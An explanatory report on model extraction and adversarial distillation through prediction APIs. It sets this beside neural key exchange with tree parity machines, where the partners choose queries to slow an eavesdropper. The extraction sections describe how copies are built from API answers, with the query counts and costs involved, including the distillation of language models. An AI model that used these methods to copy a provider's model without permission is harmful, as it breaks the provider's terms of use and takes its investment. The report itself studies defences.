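# Can a model's owner slow imitation through its API by choosing the queries, as partners do in neural key exchange?

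## Copying a model by asking it questions

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers, without access to the model itself. A party that does this without the owner's permission is an imitator. Extraction worries companies that sell access to their models, since any answer they sell can be used to train a rival product. Physicists who work on neural cryptography have studied a similar contest since 2001. Two small neural networks arrive at a shared secret by exchanging outputs in public, while an attacker uses a third network to try to learn the secret from the exchange. The two partners can slow the attacker by choosing the inputs. Whether a model's owner could use the same method depends on how similar the two contests are.

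### Models, weights and APIs

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of numbers called weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing negative values with zero. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs with the desired ones on many examples and adjusting the weights a little each time to reduce the difference. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) counts both the weights and the architecture (the number, size and type of the layers) as the model that an owner wants to protect.

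Both are expensive to get right. In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues cited a training run that cost $61,000 in hardware as an example of a high price. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes two ways to deploy a model for other people to use. The owner can publish the weights, which gives the model away, or keep them on its own servers and offer access through an API (application programming interface). A customer's software sends an input, called a query, through the API and gets an output back. Extraction through queries is a concern only for models behind an API.

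APIs differ in how much they return. An image classifier might return only the most likely label ("cat"), that label with a confidence value, or a confidence value for every possible label. A language model returns text. In general, the more an answer contains, the more an imitator can learn from it.

### From answers to training data

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues gave the first systematic description of this threat. They pointed to a tension in selling predictions, since the owner lets anyone who pays query the model but still hopes to keep it confidential. They trained models in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services to stand in for a victim's, then built copies that matched the originals on every input they tested.

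Logistic regression, the simplest case in their paper, shows why a small model has so little protection. It takes d input features, forms the weighted sum w·x + β, and converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Anyone can reverse that conversion, so each probability the API returns gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns (the d weights in w, and β), and d + 1 answers to suitably varied inputs are enough to solve for all of them. Across their test models this took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The number of queries does not depend on how much data the owner used in training.

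The weights of a large network are too numerous and too intricately arranged to solve for this way, so an imitator usually trains a new network instead. The imitator sends inputs to the owner's model as queries, then trains the new network on those inputs, using the model's answers in place of human labels. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Their original model learned from about 73,000 labelled images and classified 97.4% of test images correctly. A copy trained on 250 answers reached 95.8%, and one trained on 4,000 answers reached 97.1%.

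The imitator that made those copies also had the rest of the images, without labels, and used a training method that learns from unlabelled data. With 250 answers and nothing else, accuracy was 79.3%. An imitator can make up for missing answers with data from elsewhere, which is a reason to be cautious about any defence that only counts queries.

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Much of it is legitimate, as when companies distil their own large models into smaller ones that run faster and cost less. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates this authorized distillation from adversarial distillation, which often breaks the provider's terms of use. An authorized developer may train the student on the teacher's internal activations, but an imitator generally gets only outputs. The quality of the copy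 then depends partly on how many outputs the imitator can collect and how much computing power is available for training.

Language models can be copied in much the same way. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter teacher answer 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general instruction-following, then trained a 7-billion-parameter student on the answers. Jiang estimates that copying capabilities this way takes a few thousand queries and costs tens of dollars. That estimate fits a student that, like Jiang's, is already competent and only needs improvement. Large AI companies have reported far bigger campaigns to copy their models.

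### What counts as a copy

Imitators want different things, and a defence that frustrates one of them may do nothing against another. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three aims.

- **Task accuracy.** The copy should be right as often as the original, or more often, on inputs typical of the task. It need not make the same mistakes.
- **Fidelity.** The copy should give the same answers as the original, mistakes included. The measure is the probability that the two agree on an input drawn from some chosen distribution.
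- **Functional equivalence.** The copy should agree with the original on every possible input, including inputs that nobody would ever send in practice.

Accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the original model makes errors, because a faithful copy repeats them. Someone who wants a product to sell would gladly correct those errors, but someone who wants to study the original in private, for example to find inputs that fool it, needs the copy to reproduce them.

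Recovering the owner's exact weights would go beyond all three, but for common kinds of network this is impossible, however many answers the model gives. For example, if a network's neurons replace negative values with zero, doubling the weights and constant that feed one neuron and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. Reordering the neurons within a layer also leaves the output unchanged. Answers can at best narrow the possibilities to the set of networks that behave identically to the owner's.

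Jagielski and colleagues achieved functional equivalence for networks with a single hidden layer when the API returned raw, high-precision scores. They also proved that for some networks, it takes a number of queries exponential in the network's width, because such a network can return zero everywhere except in a tiny region that the imitator has to find by chance.

A copy made by training has limited fidelity to the original. Two training runs on identical data produce somewhat different networks, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. On a small set of clothing images, copies agreed with the original on about 93.4% of test inputs even though the imitator had the original's exact training data. Fixing the randomness as well raised this only to 93.7%.

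So imitating a large model usually doesn't produce a duplicate. But a commercial imitator mostly wants task accuracy, which is the easiest of the three aims, so a defence of the owner's business has to make that aim harder to achieve.

### Alice, Bob and Eve

In a standard example from cryptography, Alice and Bob want to exchange secret messages over a public channel while Eve listens. Fast encryption methods require both partners to hold the same key, so they must agree on one even though Eve hears everything sent over the channel. *Neural Synchronization and Cryptography* (Ruttor, 2007) lists three solutions. Alice and Bob can meet in private, which is often impractical. They can use public-key cryptography, in which each partner publishes one key and keeps a matching one secret. Or they can follow a key-exchange protocol, a sequence of public messages from which both partners, but not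 Eve, can compute the same key. Standard protocols of this kind rely on problems in number theory, such as factorizing very large numbers.

*Secure exchange of information by synchronization of neural networks* (Kanter, Kinzel and Kanter, 2001) proposed a key-exchange protocol that does not use number theory. Alice and Bob each run a small network, called a tree parity machine, with random secret weights. Both networks receive the same public inputs. The partners exchange the outputs, and each adjusts its weights using them. After hundreds of steps the two sets of weights match (up to a change of sign in the 2001 version), and the partners use them as the key.

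Ruttor assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that Eve hears every message and knows the full algorithm. She cannot change the messages, and she is at a disadvantage because Alice and Bob react to each other but never to her.

This makes Eve a passive attacker, one who sees only inputs and outputs that other people produced. An imitator at an API is an active attacker because it chooses the inputs itself. (Cryptographers also call an attacker active if it alters messages in transit, but that has little to do with extraction.) CNAS notes that with language models, a developer can target specific skills by deciding what to ask and how often. This difference between Eve and the imitator matters because the protection in neural key exchange depends on Eve having no influence over the conversation.

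### What "slow" can mean

An owner could try to make copying take more queries. Tramèr and colleagues tested the most obvious measure, returning labels without confidence values. For neural networks and regressions with several classes, copying then took up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of inputs.

The cost of copying a model through its API depends partly on what the owner charges per query. In 2016 Google's minimum price was 50 cents per thousand queries. Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 queries to copy one of their small neural networks, which would have cost less than six dollars at that price. At a hundred times the price, it would have cost about 560 dollars, still a small sum for a business.

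Delay can also be measured in time. BigML's service needed about half a second per answer, so copying a decision tree with 4,013 queries took some 35 minutes. Time is the natural unit in neural key exchange because the partners and the listener all work through the same sequence of inputs. In one set of simulations, Kanter and colleagues found that a listening network took on average about 125 times as long to learn the weights as the partners took to agree on them.

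Finally, the owner can leave the imitator's budget alone and aim for a worse copy. Jiang measures this by dividing the student's score after training on defended answers by its score after training on undefended ones. A ratio of 1 means the defence had no effect. Jiang also measures how much the defence degrades the answers honest customers receive. Any claim about slowing imitation needs this second number, because an owner can always stop imitation by switching the API off.

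Slowing imitation is a weaker goal than preventing it, because it only makes a copy more expensive, and an imitator who can pay still gets one. NIST warns that well-resourced attackers can get around query limits and the detection of suspicious queries. The imitator also needs to succeed only once, because the copy lasts and, as CNAS points out, other developers can then distil from it. Slowing can still be worthwhile when the imitator's motive is to avoid the owner's charges. Copying then makes sense only while it costs less than those charges, so a high enough price removes the motive. A higher price does not address imitators who want the model for reasons other than saving money.

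In neural key exchange, delaying the eavesdropper is almost the same as stopping her. Alice and Bob stop transmitting once their weights match, and if Eve has not caught up by then, she has missed the key. An API has no such endpoint, because the model keeps answering as long as the owner sells access. The nearest equivalent is obsolescence, since a copy loses value once the owner releases something better.

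In the original protocol, the public inputs were random. In *Neural cryptography with queries*, Ruttor, Kinzel and Kanter let Alice and Bob take turns choosing them, each picking inputs correlated with its own secret weights. With well-chosen settings, this lowered Eve's chance of success without lengthening the average time the partners needed. At an API, attackers and honest customers choose the inputs. If the model's owner took over some of that choice, by selecting or steering the inputs the model answers, would an imitator need more queries, money or time to make a copy of a given quality, or get a worse copy for the same budget, without burdening honest customers more than they would accept?

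## How two neural networks agree on a key while a third listens

A tree parity machine is a very small neural network with K hidden units (usually three), each with N inputs that no other unit shares. Every input is +1 or −1. Every weight is a whole number from −L to +L, where L is the synaptic depth. A network with K = 3, N = 100 and L = 3, a common size in the early simulations, has 300 weights with seven possible values each.

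A hidden unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the square root of N. This scaled sum is the unit's local field. The unit outputs its sign, σ, which is +1 or −1 (a sum of exactly zero counts as −1). The output of the whole network, τ, is the product of the hidden units' outputs:

τ = σ₁ × σ₂ × σ₃

The network transmits only τ. When τ is +1, either all three hidden units or exactly one output +1, so there are four possible combinations. Kinzel and Kanter, in *Neural Cryptography*, point out that neither the partner nor a listener can tell from τ which combination occurred. The protocol depends on this ambiguity because the hidden outputs determine which weights change.

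### One round of the protocol

The values of K, N and L are public. Starting from their secret weights, Alice and Bob repeat the following steps.

1. They generate a random input for every hidden unit, in public.
2. Each computes τ and sends it to the other.
3. If the two bits differ, both leave their weights alone and go on to the next input.
4. If the bits agree, each partner updates only the hidden units whose output σ equals τ. The simplest rule adds the input to the weights. Any weight that would pass +L or −L stops at that limit.

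After enough rounds the two networks' weights match, and from then on they change identically. Klimov, Mityagin and Shamir suggest in *Analysis of Neural Cryptography* that the partners can recognise this when they see the expected outputs for 20 to 30 rounds in a row. They then stop and compute a key from the weights.

In the original version by Kanter and colleagues, the partners updated their weights when their bits differed, so their weights ended up with opposite signs. Klimov and colleagues showed that this is a mirror image of the version above, which most later work uses.

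Three update rules are common. The random-walk rule adds the input, as in step 4. The Hebbian rule adds the input multiplied by τ, and the anti-Hebbian rule subtracts that product. All three make the partners' weights match, but they differ in how well they resist attack.

A very small example, with K = 3, N = 2 and L = 2, shows what an update does. The division by √N does not affect any sign, so the table leaves it out.

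| Hidden unit | Public input | Alice's weights | Alice's sum | Bob's weights | Bob's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+1, −1) | (2, −1) | 3 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (+1, +1) | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, −2) | −1 |
| 3 | (−1, +1) | (−1, 2) | 3 | (2, 1) | −1 |

Alice's hidden outputs are all +1, so her τ is +1. Bob's are +1, −1 and −1, so his τ is also +1. The bits agree, so both partners update, but Alice changes all three of her units and Bob changes only unit 1.

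In unit 1, Alice's weights would become (3, −2), but the limit caps the first at 2, so she gets (2, −2). Bob gets (2, −1), so their first weights, which differed by 1, are now equal. In unit 2, Alice moves to (2, 2) while Bob stays at (1, −2). Their first weights, which were equal, now differ by 1, and the gap between their second weights has grown from 3 to 4. The weights in unit 3 also move further apart, with the gap between the first weights growing from 3 to 4.

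So one round can bring the networks closer in one unit and drive them apart in another. An update that moves both partners' weights in the same direction, as in unit 1, is an attractive step, which on average raises the overlap between the networks. An update that changes a unit in only one network, as in units 2 and 3, is a repulsive step, which on average lowers the overlap.

### Why the weights meet

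Attractive steps bring the weights together because the weights have limits. Suppose one of Alice's weights is −1 and Bob's matching weight is 2. As long as both move together, the gap stays at 3. When one reaches a limit and stops, the other keeps moving towards it, and the gap shrinks by 1. Random inputs repeatedly push the pair against the limits until the two weights are equal, and later attractive steps keep them equal.

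Ruttor calculated that a pair of weights with random starting values needs about 4/3 × L² attractive steps to meet when L is large. The networks match only when their slowest pair has met, which adds a factor that grows only with the logarithm of N. In Kinzel and Kanter's simulations with 300 weights per network and L = 3, the partners typically needed around 400 rounds. Networks with thousands of weights took about as long, so the partners can match their weights by exchanging far fewer bits than they have weights.

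Neither partner learns the other's starting weights. The networks end up in a common state that depends on both sets of starting weights and on the inputs. An eavesdropper has no fixed target to learn because both networks' weights keep changing.

### Why Eve lags behind

In the simplest attack, Eve copies Bob. She runs a tree parity machine of the same size with her own random weights and feeds it the public inputs. Whenever Alice and Bob update, she updates the hidden units whose output equals Alice's τ.

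In the example above, suppose Eve's network gives the same hidden outputs as Alice's in units 1 and 2, but has weights (−1, −2) in unit 3. Her sum there is −1, so her hidden output and her τ are both −1. If Bob's τ had been −1, it would have differed from Alice's, and he and Alice would both have skipped the round. But Bob's τ matched Alice's, so Alice changes the weights in her third unit from (−1, 2) to (−2, 2), while Eve leaves hers unchanged. One of Eve's two weights in that unit matched Alice's before the round, and now neither does.

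For three hidden units, the size of this disadvantage has an exact formula. Let ε be the probability that a given hidden unit has different outputs in two networks, and suppose that it is the same for all three units. (It depends only on the overlap ρ: ε = arccos(ρ)/π.) Alice and Bob update only if their bits agree, which happens when none of their units disagree, with probability (1 − ε)³, or when exactly two do, with probability 3(1 − ε)ε². A given unit is one of the two in two-thirds of those cases. So, when the partners update, the probability of a repulsive step in a given unit is

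P(partners) = 2(1 − ε)ε² / [(1 − ε)³ + 3(1 − ε)ε²]

P(simple listener) = ε

With ε = 0.2, which corresponds to an overlap of about 0.81, the partners' probability is 0.064/0.608, or about 0.105, while Eve's is 0.2. The partners get this lower probability by discarding about 39% of the inputs. The ratio between the two probabilities grows as the networks become more alike. With ε = 0.05, the partners' probability is about 0.0055 and Eve's is 0.05, roughly nine times as high.

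Eve sees every skipped round and skips it too, but she learns only when Alice's and Bob's networks disagreed with each other. She needs Alice to skip the rounds in which Alice's network disagrees with Eve's, but she can't make Alice do this.

### L squared against an exponential

A twofold or ninefold difference in the rate of repulsive steps makes Eve much more than a few times slower, because the effect of a step depends on how similar the networks already are. Attractive steps raise the overlap most when the networks have little in common and do nothing once they match, while repulsive steps do no harm at the start and the most harm when the networks are nearly identical.

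For Alice and Bob, repulsive steps become rare quickly enough that each round, on average, raises the overlap until they match fully. For Eve, gains and losses balance at some overlap below 1, and her network hovers around that level unless she gets an unusually lucky run of attractive steps. For networks with two hidden units and L = 3, Klimov and colleagues found this balance point where a listener's hidden units gave the same output as Alice's on about 80% of inputs. Once she reached it, further rounds tended to undo her progress.

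Kanter and colleagues tested how hard it is for a listener to finish matching a partner's network by giving it all but one of the N weights in each hidden unit. The listener's network was still quite likely to drift away until it no longer resembled the partner's.

The synaptic depth L determines how long the partners and Eve each need. Ruttor showed that the change in overlap from a single step shrinks in proportion to 1/L², so the time the partners need grows as L². Smaller steps also shrink Eve's fluctuations around her balance point, and a fluctuation large enough to carry her to a full match becomes exponentially rare. Her average learning time therefore grows exponentially with L. In simulations with N = 101, Kanter and colleagues measured average learning times of 58 rounds for L = 1, 1,480 for L = 2, 90,380 for L = 3 and about ten million for L = 4.

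Some networks lack this gap. A network with a single hidden unit is a simple perceptron, and τ is the hidden unit's output, so Eve always knows which weights Alice changes and can make the same change. Klimov and colleagues add that, after a short initial period, the public inputs alone determine the weights of such a network, so anyone who mimics the partners ends up with their key. According to Kinzel and Kanter, the committee machine, whose output is the majority of its hidden units, also lacks the gap, so hidden units alone are not enough to create it.

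Using more hidden units does not help either. Ruttor found that with four or more, Alice and Bob have their own balance point below a full match, and the time they need also grows exponentially with L. Three is the most they can use and still synchronize quickly, while one or two give too little protection against attacks stronger than simple listening.

### Secrets from public discussion

Eve has heard everything, and in principle she could try all possible starting weights and keep those that reproduce the recorded outputs. Kinzel and Kanter report that all the starting weights she keeps lead to the same final weights, so the public record is enough to determine the key. Alice and Bob are protected by the amount of computation this search would take, since a network with 300 weights and L = 3 has about 10²⁵³ possible sets of starting weights.

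No protocol that relies on public messages alone can give two parties who share nothing beforehand a key that stays secret from an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. Jost, Maurer and Ribeiro recall the proof in *Information-Theoretic Secret-Key Agreement*. Maurer (1993), in *Secret key agreement by public discussion from common information*, avoided this limit by changing the starting conditions. Suppose that a satellite broadcasts random bits, and that Alice, Bob and Eve each receive them with some errors. Alice and Bob can then produce a secret key by talking in public, and Eve cannot learn it even with unlimited computing power. This works even if her reception is much better than theirs, as long as it is not perfect.

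One method, the parity-check protocol, is closely related to what the neural partners do. Alice and Bob divide their received bits into pairs and announce whether the two bits in each pair are equal or different. If their announcements disagree, they discard the pair. Otherwise they keep its first bit. If a fifth of Bob's bits differ from Alice's, independently of each other, only about 6% of the bits they keep will differ. The same calculation, 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.8²), gives the rate of repulsive steps for tree parity machines with two hidden units. In both cases the partners discard the rounds in which their announced values differ, and Eve has to accept their selection even when it doesn't help her.

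Cryptographers call this stage "advantage distillation" because Alice and Bob extract bits that they know more about than Eve does. The term is unrelated to model distillation.

Jost and colleagues proved that if Eve's antenna is Q times as large as the partners', the number of secret bits they can extract per broadcast bit falls as 1/Q² but never reaches zero. The proof covers every strategy Eve could use. Neural key exchange has no such proof. Eve receives its public messages without errors, so a better algorithm might be all she needs to learn the key.

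### Better ways to listen

Klimov and colleagues described three better algorithms within a year of the protocol's publication. They tested them on the protocol with random inputs, at about the size its inventors had recommended (K = 3, L = 3, N = 101).

Their geometric attack uses the local fields in Eve's own network. When her τ differs from Alice's, at least one of her hidden units must be wrong. It is most likely the unit whose local field is closest to zero, since a small difference in weights is enough to flip that field's sign. Eve reverses that unit's output, then updates her weights as if the unit had produced the reversed output itself. This avoids some repulsive steps, but not all, because she sometimes reverses the wrong unit. Klimov and colleagues ran 100 such networks from different random starting weights, and with a probability above 90% at least one of them matched Alice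 before Bob did. If the runs are independent, a success rate of 2.3% per network is enough to produce this result.

A collection of networks helps Eve even though she can't tell at first which of them has succeeded, because she can try every resulting key on the encrypted messages and look for text that makes sense.

In the genetic attack, Eve handles the ambiguity of τ by trying all the possibilities. She starts with one network. Each time the partners update, she replaces every network with four variants, one for each combination of hidden outputs that could have produced Alice's bit. When the population reaches a limit, she deletes the networks that predict Alice's output wrongly and updates the rest normally. With a limit of 2,500 networks, at least one matched Alice before Bob did in more than half of the tests.

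In the third attack, Eve keeps a table of probabilities for the possible values of each weight instead of training a network. After each round, she updates each table according to how likely it is that the partners changed that weight. By the time the partners finished, the correct value had a probability near 1 in most cases. Klimov and colleagues concluded that the protocol was "completely insecure".

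The physicists responded by increasing the synaptic depth, L. In *A secure key-exchange protocol with an absence of injective functions*, Mislovaty, Perchenok and colleagues simulated the geometric attack at larger values of L. They counted an attack as successful if Eve had 98% of the weights right when the partners finished. Her success rate fell roughly as 1.4 × e^(−0.41L), which is about 2% at L = 10. By their fitted curves, doubling L to 20 makes the exchange a little less than four times as long and divides Eve's success rate by about 60. To counter the attack that tracks probabilities, they proposed shuffling some of the weights in each round by a public rule, to make Eve's probability tables less precise.

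Mislovaty and colleagues also judged, wrongly, that majority-vote attacks were weaker than the geometric attack. *Cooperating Attackers in Neural Cryptography* (Shacham, Klein and colleagues, 2004) described a majority attack that did not weaken as L increased.

Their Eve runs 100 networks, each starting from its own random weights. For about the first third of the exchange, each network follows the geometric attack separately. After that, in every second round, Eve corrects the networks whose output is wrong, finds the most common of the four combinations of hidden outputs, and updates all 100 networks according to it. If the networks' errors were independent, a large majority would almost always be right. Identical updates make the errors less independent, so Eve starts the voting late and uses it only in alternate rounds.

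With the Hebbian rule, the majority attack found 98% of the weights in about half of the exchanges, and this success rate stayed near one half as L grew. The success rate of a single network using the geometric attack fell exponentially with L. Shacham and colleagues concluded that the protocol was insecure in this form, because Alice and Bob could no longer make it more secure by lengthening the exchange.

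This result depends on the update rule. Under the Hebbian rule, weights tend to pile up near +L and −L. Ruttor found that with the random-walk rule, which keeps weights evenly spread, the majority attack's success again falls exponentially with L, though more slowly than the geometric attack's. Shacham and colleagues thought the anti-Hebbian rule would be as weak as the Hebbian rule in very large networks, but Ruttor considered it secure against the majority attack.

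*Genetic attack on neural cryptography* (Ruttor, Kinzel and colleagues, 2005) compared the geometric, genetic and majority attacks under the random-walk rule. The genetic attack, now with up to 4,096 networks, was the most effective when L was small, but the majority attack did better when L was larger. To keep the genetic attack's success rate constant as L increased, Eve had to enlarge its population exponentially. All three success rates fell exponentially once L was large enough. Ruttor and colleagues acknowledged that this conclusion was extrapolated from simulations and that they had no proof that breaking the protocol is hard. Their comparison leaves out the attack that tracks probabilities.

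Even if the extrapolation holds, safety with random inputs takes many rounds. Ruttor estimated that, for networks with N = 1,000, Alice and Bob would need L = 57 and about 160,000 rounds to reduce the best of the three attacks to one success in 10,000, which is still a high rate by the standards of cryptography. The number of rounds was a reason to look for an advantage beyond skipping bad rounds, and the partners found one by choosing the inputs themselves.

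## What changes when the partners choose the inputs

With random inputs, Alice and Bob can influence the exchange only by skipping the rounds in which their output bits differ. In *Neural cryptography with queries*, Ruttor and colleagues gave them more control by letting them take turns designing inputs based on their own secret weights. These inputs are defender-chosen queries, because the partner who chooses each one wants to keep the secret.

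Letting the partners choose the inputs was meant to counter the majority attack, in which Eve's networks vote on each update. With random inputs, this attack worked against the Hebbian rule however large the partners made the synaptic depth L. Mislovaty, Klein and colleagues (2004), including two of the protocol's inventors, acknowledged in *Security of neural cryptography* that cooperating attackers could find the key. Ruttor and colleagues therefore tested queries on the Hebbian rule.

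### Building a query

A small difference in weights can flip the sign of a hidden unit's local field (its scaled weighted sum) when the field is near zero, but rarely does when the field is far from zero. Alice doesn't know Bob's weights, but she knows her own, so she can construct an input that gives each of her hidden units a local field of a chosen size, H, which is public.

Alice makes the query in odd rounds and Bob in even rounds. For each hidden unit, the sender first picks the sign of the local field at random, so that the query does not reveal the unit's output. The sender then looks for inputs that bring the weighted sum close to +H√N or −H√N. An approximate solution is enough, since an exact one can be hard to find, as in the knapsack problem of picking items whose sizes add up to a target. The sender starts with the largest weights and works down, deciding for each size how many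 inputs should have the same sign as their weight and how many the opposite sign. Inputs with a weight of zero are random. The round then continues as it does with random inputs.

Suppose one of Alice's hidden units has four inputs and the weights (3, −2, 1, 2), and H is 1. Since √N is 2, the weighted sum should be 2 or −2, and Alice randomly draws the plus sign. She gives the largest weight an input of the same sign, which contributes 3. She chooses inputs that make the two weights of size 2 cancel, and gives the remaining weight an input of the opposite sign, which contributes −1. One such query is (+1, −1, −1, −1), and its total is 2. If Bob's weights are (2, −2, 1, 2), his sum is 1, so his unit gives the same output as Alice's. If Eve's weights are (1, −2, 2, 3), which are less like Alice's, her sum is −2 and her unit gives the opposite output.

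Ruttor considered a simpler method in his thesis, in which the partners still use random inputs but skip those that produce an unsuitable local field. If the partners accept only a small range of local fields, they skip most rounds and the exchange takes much longer, but if they accept a wide range, they use nearly the same inputs as before and gain little. The method is relevant to an API because the owner can refuse a customer's query more easily than write one.

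### Why a small local field helps the partners

How often two networks disagree on a query depends on the overlap ρ between their weights. Let Q be the average squared weight in the sender's hidden unit, so √Q is the scaled length of its weight vector. Random inputs produce local fields that average about 0.8√Q in size. The partners choose inputs that produce a local field of size H, which they set below this average.

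If Alice's local field is H, the local field in the same unit of another network, with weights of the same overall length, varies around ρH with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²) × √Q. The two units disagree when the second field falls on the other side of zero. The probability of this is the prediction error:

ε(ρ, H) = ½ × [1 − erf( ρ/√(2(1 − ρ²)) × H/√Q )]

The error function, erf, is a standard function from statistics that is 0 at zero and approaches 1 as its argument grows. The probability of a wrong prediction is therefore one half at H = 0, whatever the overlap, and shrinks as H grows. For random inputs, this probability is arccos(ρ)/π.

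The table compares random inputs with queries for H = 0.55√Q. The last two columns show the partners' probability of a repulsive step, an update that moves two networks apart, calculated from each error rate. For a simple listener, this probability equals the error rate.

| Overlap | Error, random inputs | Error, queries | Partners' repulsive steps, random inputs | Partners' repulsive steps, queries |
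|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.052 | 0.041 |
| 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.00006 | 0.004 | almost 0 |

Queries cause more disagreement between two networks than random inputs do when their overlap is below about 0.87, and less when it is higher. The reduction in disagreement is largest when the networks nearly match, which is also when a repulsive step does the most damage. At the start, however, Alice's and Bob's networks overlap little, so queries push them apart more often than random inputs would.

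Eve usually lags behind the partners. Suppose Alice and Bob have reached an overlap of 0.9 while Eve's overlap with Alice is only 0.5. A simple listener in Eve's position then takes about six times as many repulsive steps per update as the partners do with random inputs, and about nine times as many with queries.

A query is easy for any network close to the sender's and hard for any network far from it, so the same queries would favour Eve if she were closer to Alice than Bob is. The partners have a lead over her because they can skip rounds in response to each other, and queries enlarge that lead.

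The effect also matters against the better attacks. Ruttor simulated networks with L = 5 and N = 1,000 under the random-walk rule, with H = 1.77, or about 0.56√Q. Alice and Bob still moved closer on average at every overlap, though only slightly. Networks using the geometric and majority attacks got stuck at a balance point further below a full match than with random inputs, so Eve needed an even luckier run of steps to finish.

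### How much room the partners have

The partners need a value of H between two limits. If H is too small, Alice and Bob, like Eve, cannot finish. In the example with L = 5, any value below about 1.76 gives them a balance point of their own, and the time they need rises steeply. If H is too large, Eve's networks also move closer to Alice's on average, and she nearly always succeeds.

The limits grow with L, because larger weights produce larger local fields, so Ruttor and colleagues expressed them as values of H/L. For the Hebbian rule, with K = 3 and N = 1,000, they estimated that

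- synchronization requires H/L above about 0.36;
- security against the geometric attack requires H/L below about 0.45;
- security against the majority attack with 100 networks requires H/L below about 0.38.

They ran 10,000 simulated exchanges per setting and found that one curve described Eve's success well. If α stands for H/L and α_s for the upper limit that belongs to her attack, her probability of success is approximately

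P(Eve) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(α_s − α)L))

where β is a constant that depends on the attack. Below the upper limit, Eve's chances fall exponentially as L increases. Doubling L would turn a success rate of one in 100 into roughly one in 10,000. Above the limit, a larger L makes her more successful.

Against the majority attack, the range between the two limits is very narrow. At L = 10, the partners would have to keep H between 3.6 and 3.8. Both limits on H/L are estimates from simulations, and if each were wrong by 0.01 in the unfavourable direction, no safe value would remain. The narrow range also limits the benefit of a larger L, because the exponent is proportional to the distance between H/L and the upper limit. That distance is at most 0.02 here, compared with 0.09 for the geometric attack.

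The upper limit also depends on how well Eve attacks. It fell from 0.45 to 0.38 when she used 100 cooperating networks instead of one, and a larger group or a better method might lower it further. If an attack brought the limit below 0.36, no H would be both usable and safe at large L. Ruttor defends the scheme on the grounds that no known attack does this.

At moderate values of L, random fluctuations let the partners finish even with H slightly below 0.36L, and Eve does worse than the formula predicts for H at the limit. This advantage disappears as L grows.

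The lower limit depends on the update rule, and is about 0.31 for the random-walk rule and 0.25 for the anti-Hebbian rule. The Hebbian rule pushes weights towards +L and −L, which makes the weight vectors longer, so the partners need a larger H for the same effect. The anti-Hebbian rule makes the vectors shorter. These differences disappear in very large networks.

### What the partners save

Ruttor's thesis contains the clearest measure of the benefit. It compares three attacks. To hold the best of them to one success in 10,000, the partners needed L = 57 with random inputs but only L = 18 with queries. This result is for the random-walk rule with H = 0.32L, which at large L is about 0.55√Q, the value in the table above.

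The time the partners need grows as L², so the smaller depth alone would shorten the exchange to about a tenth of its length. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because 0.32 is just above the lower limit of 0.31, and the exchange takes longer near that limit.

*Neural Key Agreement Protocol with Extended Security* (Pleşa, Gheorghe and Ipate, 2025) lists longer synchronization as a drawback of queries, while Ruttor and colleagues wrote that queries improve security without increasing the average time. These descriptions are compatible because synchronization takes longer if the partners keep L fixed and choose a small H, but if they aim for a fixed level of security, they can use a smaller L and finish sooner.

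Ruttor extrapolated the figure of one in 10,000 from a curve fitted to the success rates he measured at smaller values of L. He ran 1,000 simulated exchanges per setting for this comparison, and an attack that works once in 10,000 tries would most likely fail in all of them. He explained that successful attacks don't appear in simulations of a system that is secure enough to be useful.

The partners still need a fairly large L when they use queries, because the genetic attack remains especially strong at small L, whatever H they choose. This sets a minimum effort for a secure exchange. At larger L, each doubling of Eve's population of networks shifts the curve in her favour by the same amount, so, as with random inputs, she has to enlarge the population exponentially to keep up as L increases. Ruttor also tuned other settings of the genetic attack in Eve's favour, but this barely changed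 the result.

Hiding the inputs from Eve was less useful than choosing them. Ruttor examined a feedback mechanism that keeps some of the input values secret. It lowered Eve's success rate at a given L but lengthened the exchange, so security improved only a little for a given exchange time. Hiding all the inputs would stop Eve, but Alice and Bob would need a shared secret beforehand to generate the same inputs, and key exchange is meant for people who don't have one.

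### Do the queries give the weights away?

Unlike a random input, a query depends on Alice's weights. Because H is public, Eve learns from each of Alice's queries that, for every hidden unit, a particular weighted sum of Alice's weights is close to either +H√N or −H√N. She also sees the output bit. If Eve could combine enough of these facts, the queries might help her more than they hinder her.

Ruttor and colleagues pointed out that a query is almost perpendicular to the weight vector. With N = 1,000 and H = 0.55√Q, the overlap between the two is about 0.017, compared with an average of about 0.025 for a random input. This doesn't answer the objection, because Eve knows approximately how far a query is from perpendicular to Alice's weights, which she doesn't know for a random input, and this narrows down what the weights can be.

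They also counted how many weight vectors fit a single query. For one hidden unit with N = 100, L = 10 and a local field of 10, 2.8 × 10¹²⁹ of the 21¹⁰⁰ (about 1.7 × 10¹³²) possible vectors fit, so the query rules out all but about one in 600. They concluded that Eve cannot gain useful information from queries, but this one supplies about nine of the roughly 439 bits needed to specify the weight vector.

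The example overstates the leak in one respect, because it sets H equal to L, far above the secure range. With H = 3.7, inside that range, the same calculation leaves about one vector in 180, a leak of seven or eight bits. The partners also only approximate their chosen H, which makes each query slightly less informative.

The reply is convincing for a single query, but an exchange at this depth takes thousands of rounds. If Alice's weights stayed the same, around fifty queries like the one in the example would supply as many bits as it takes to specify her weight vector, and few vectors would be likely to fit them all.

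A partner's weights change, so Eve cannot simply add up what she learns. But in each round a hidden unit either keeps its weights or shifts them by an input that Eve has seen, and she is uncertain only about which units moved. What she learned from earlier queries therefore remains partly useful. The number of vectors that fit one query is a poor guide to how many fit a whole exchange.

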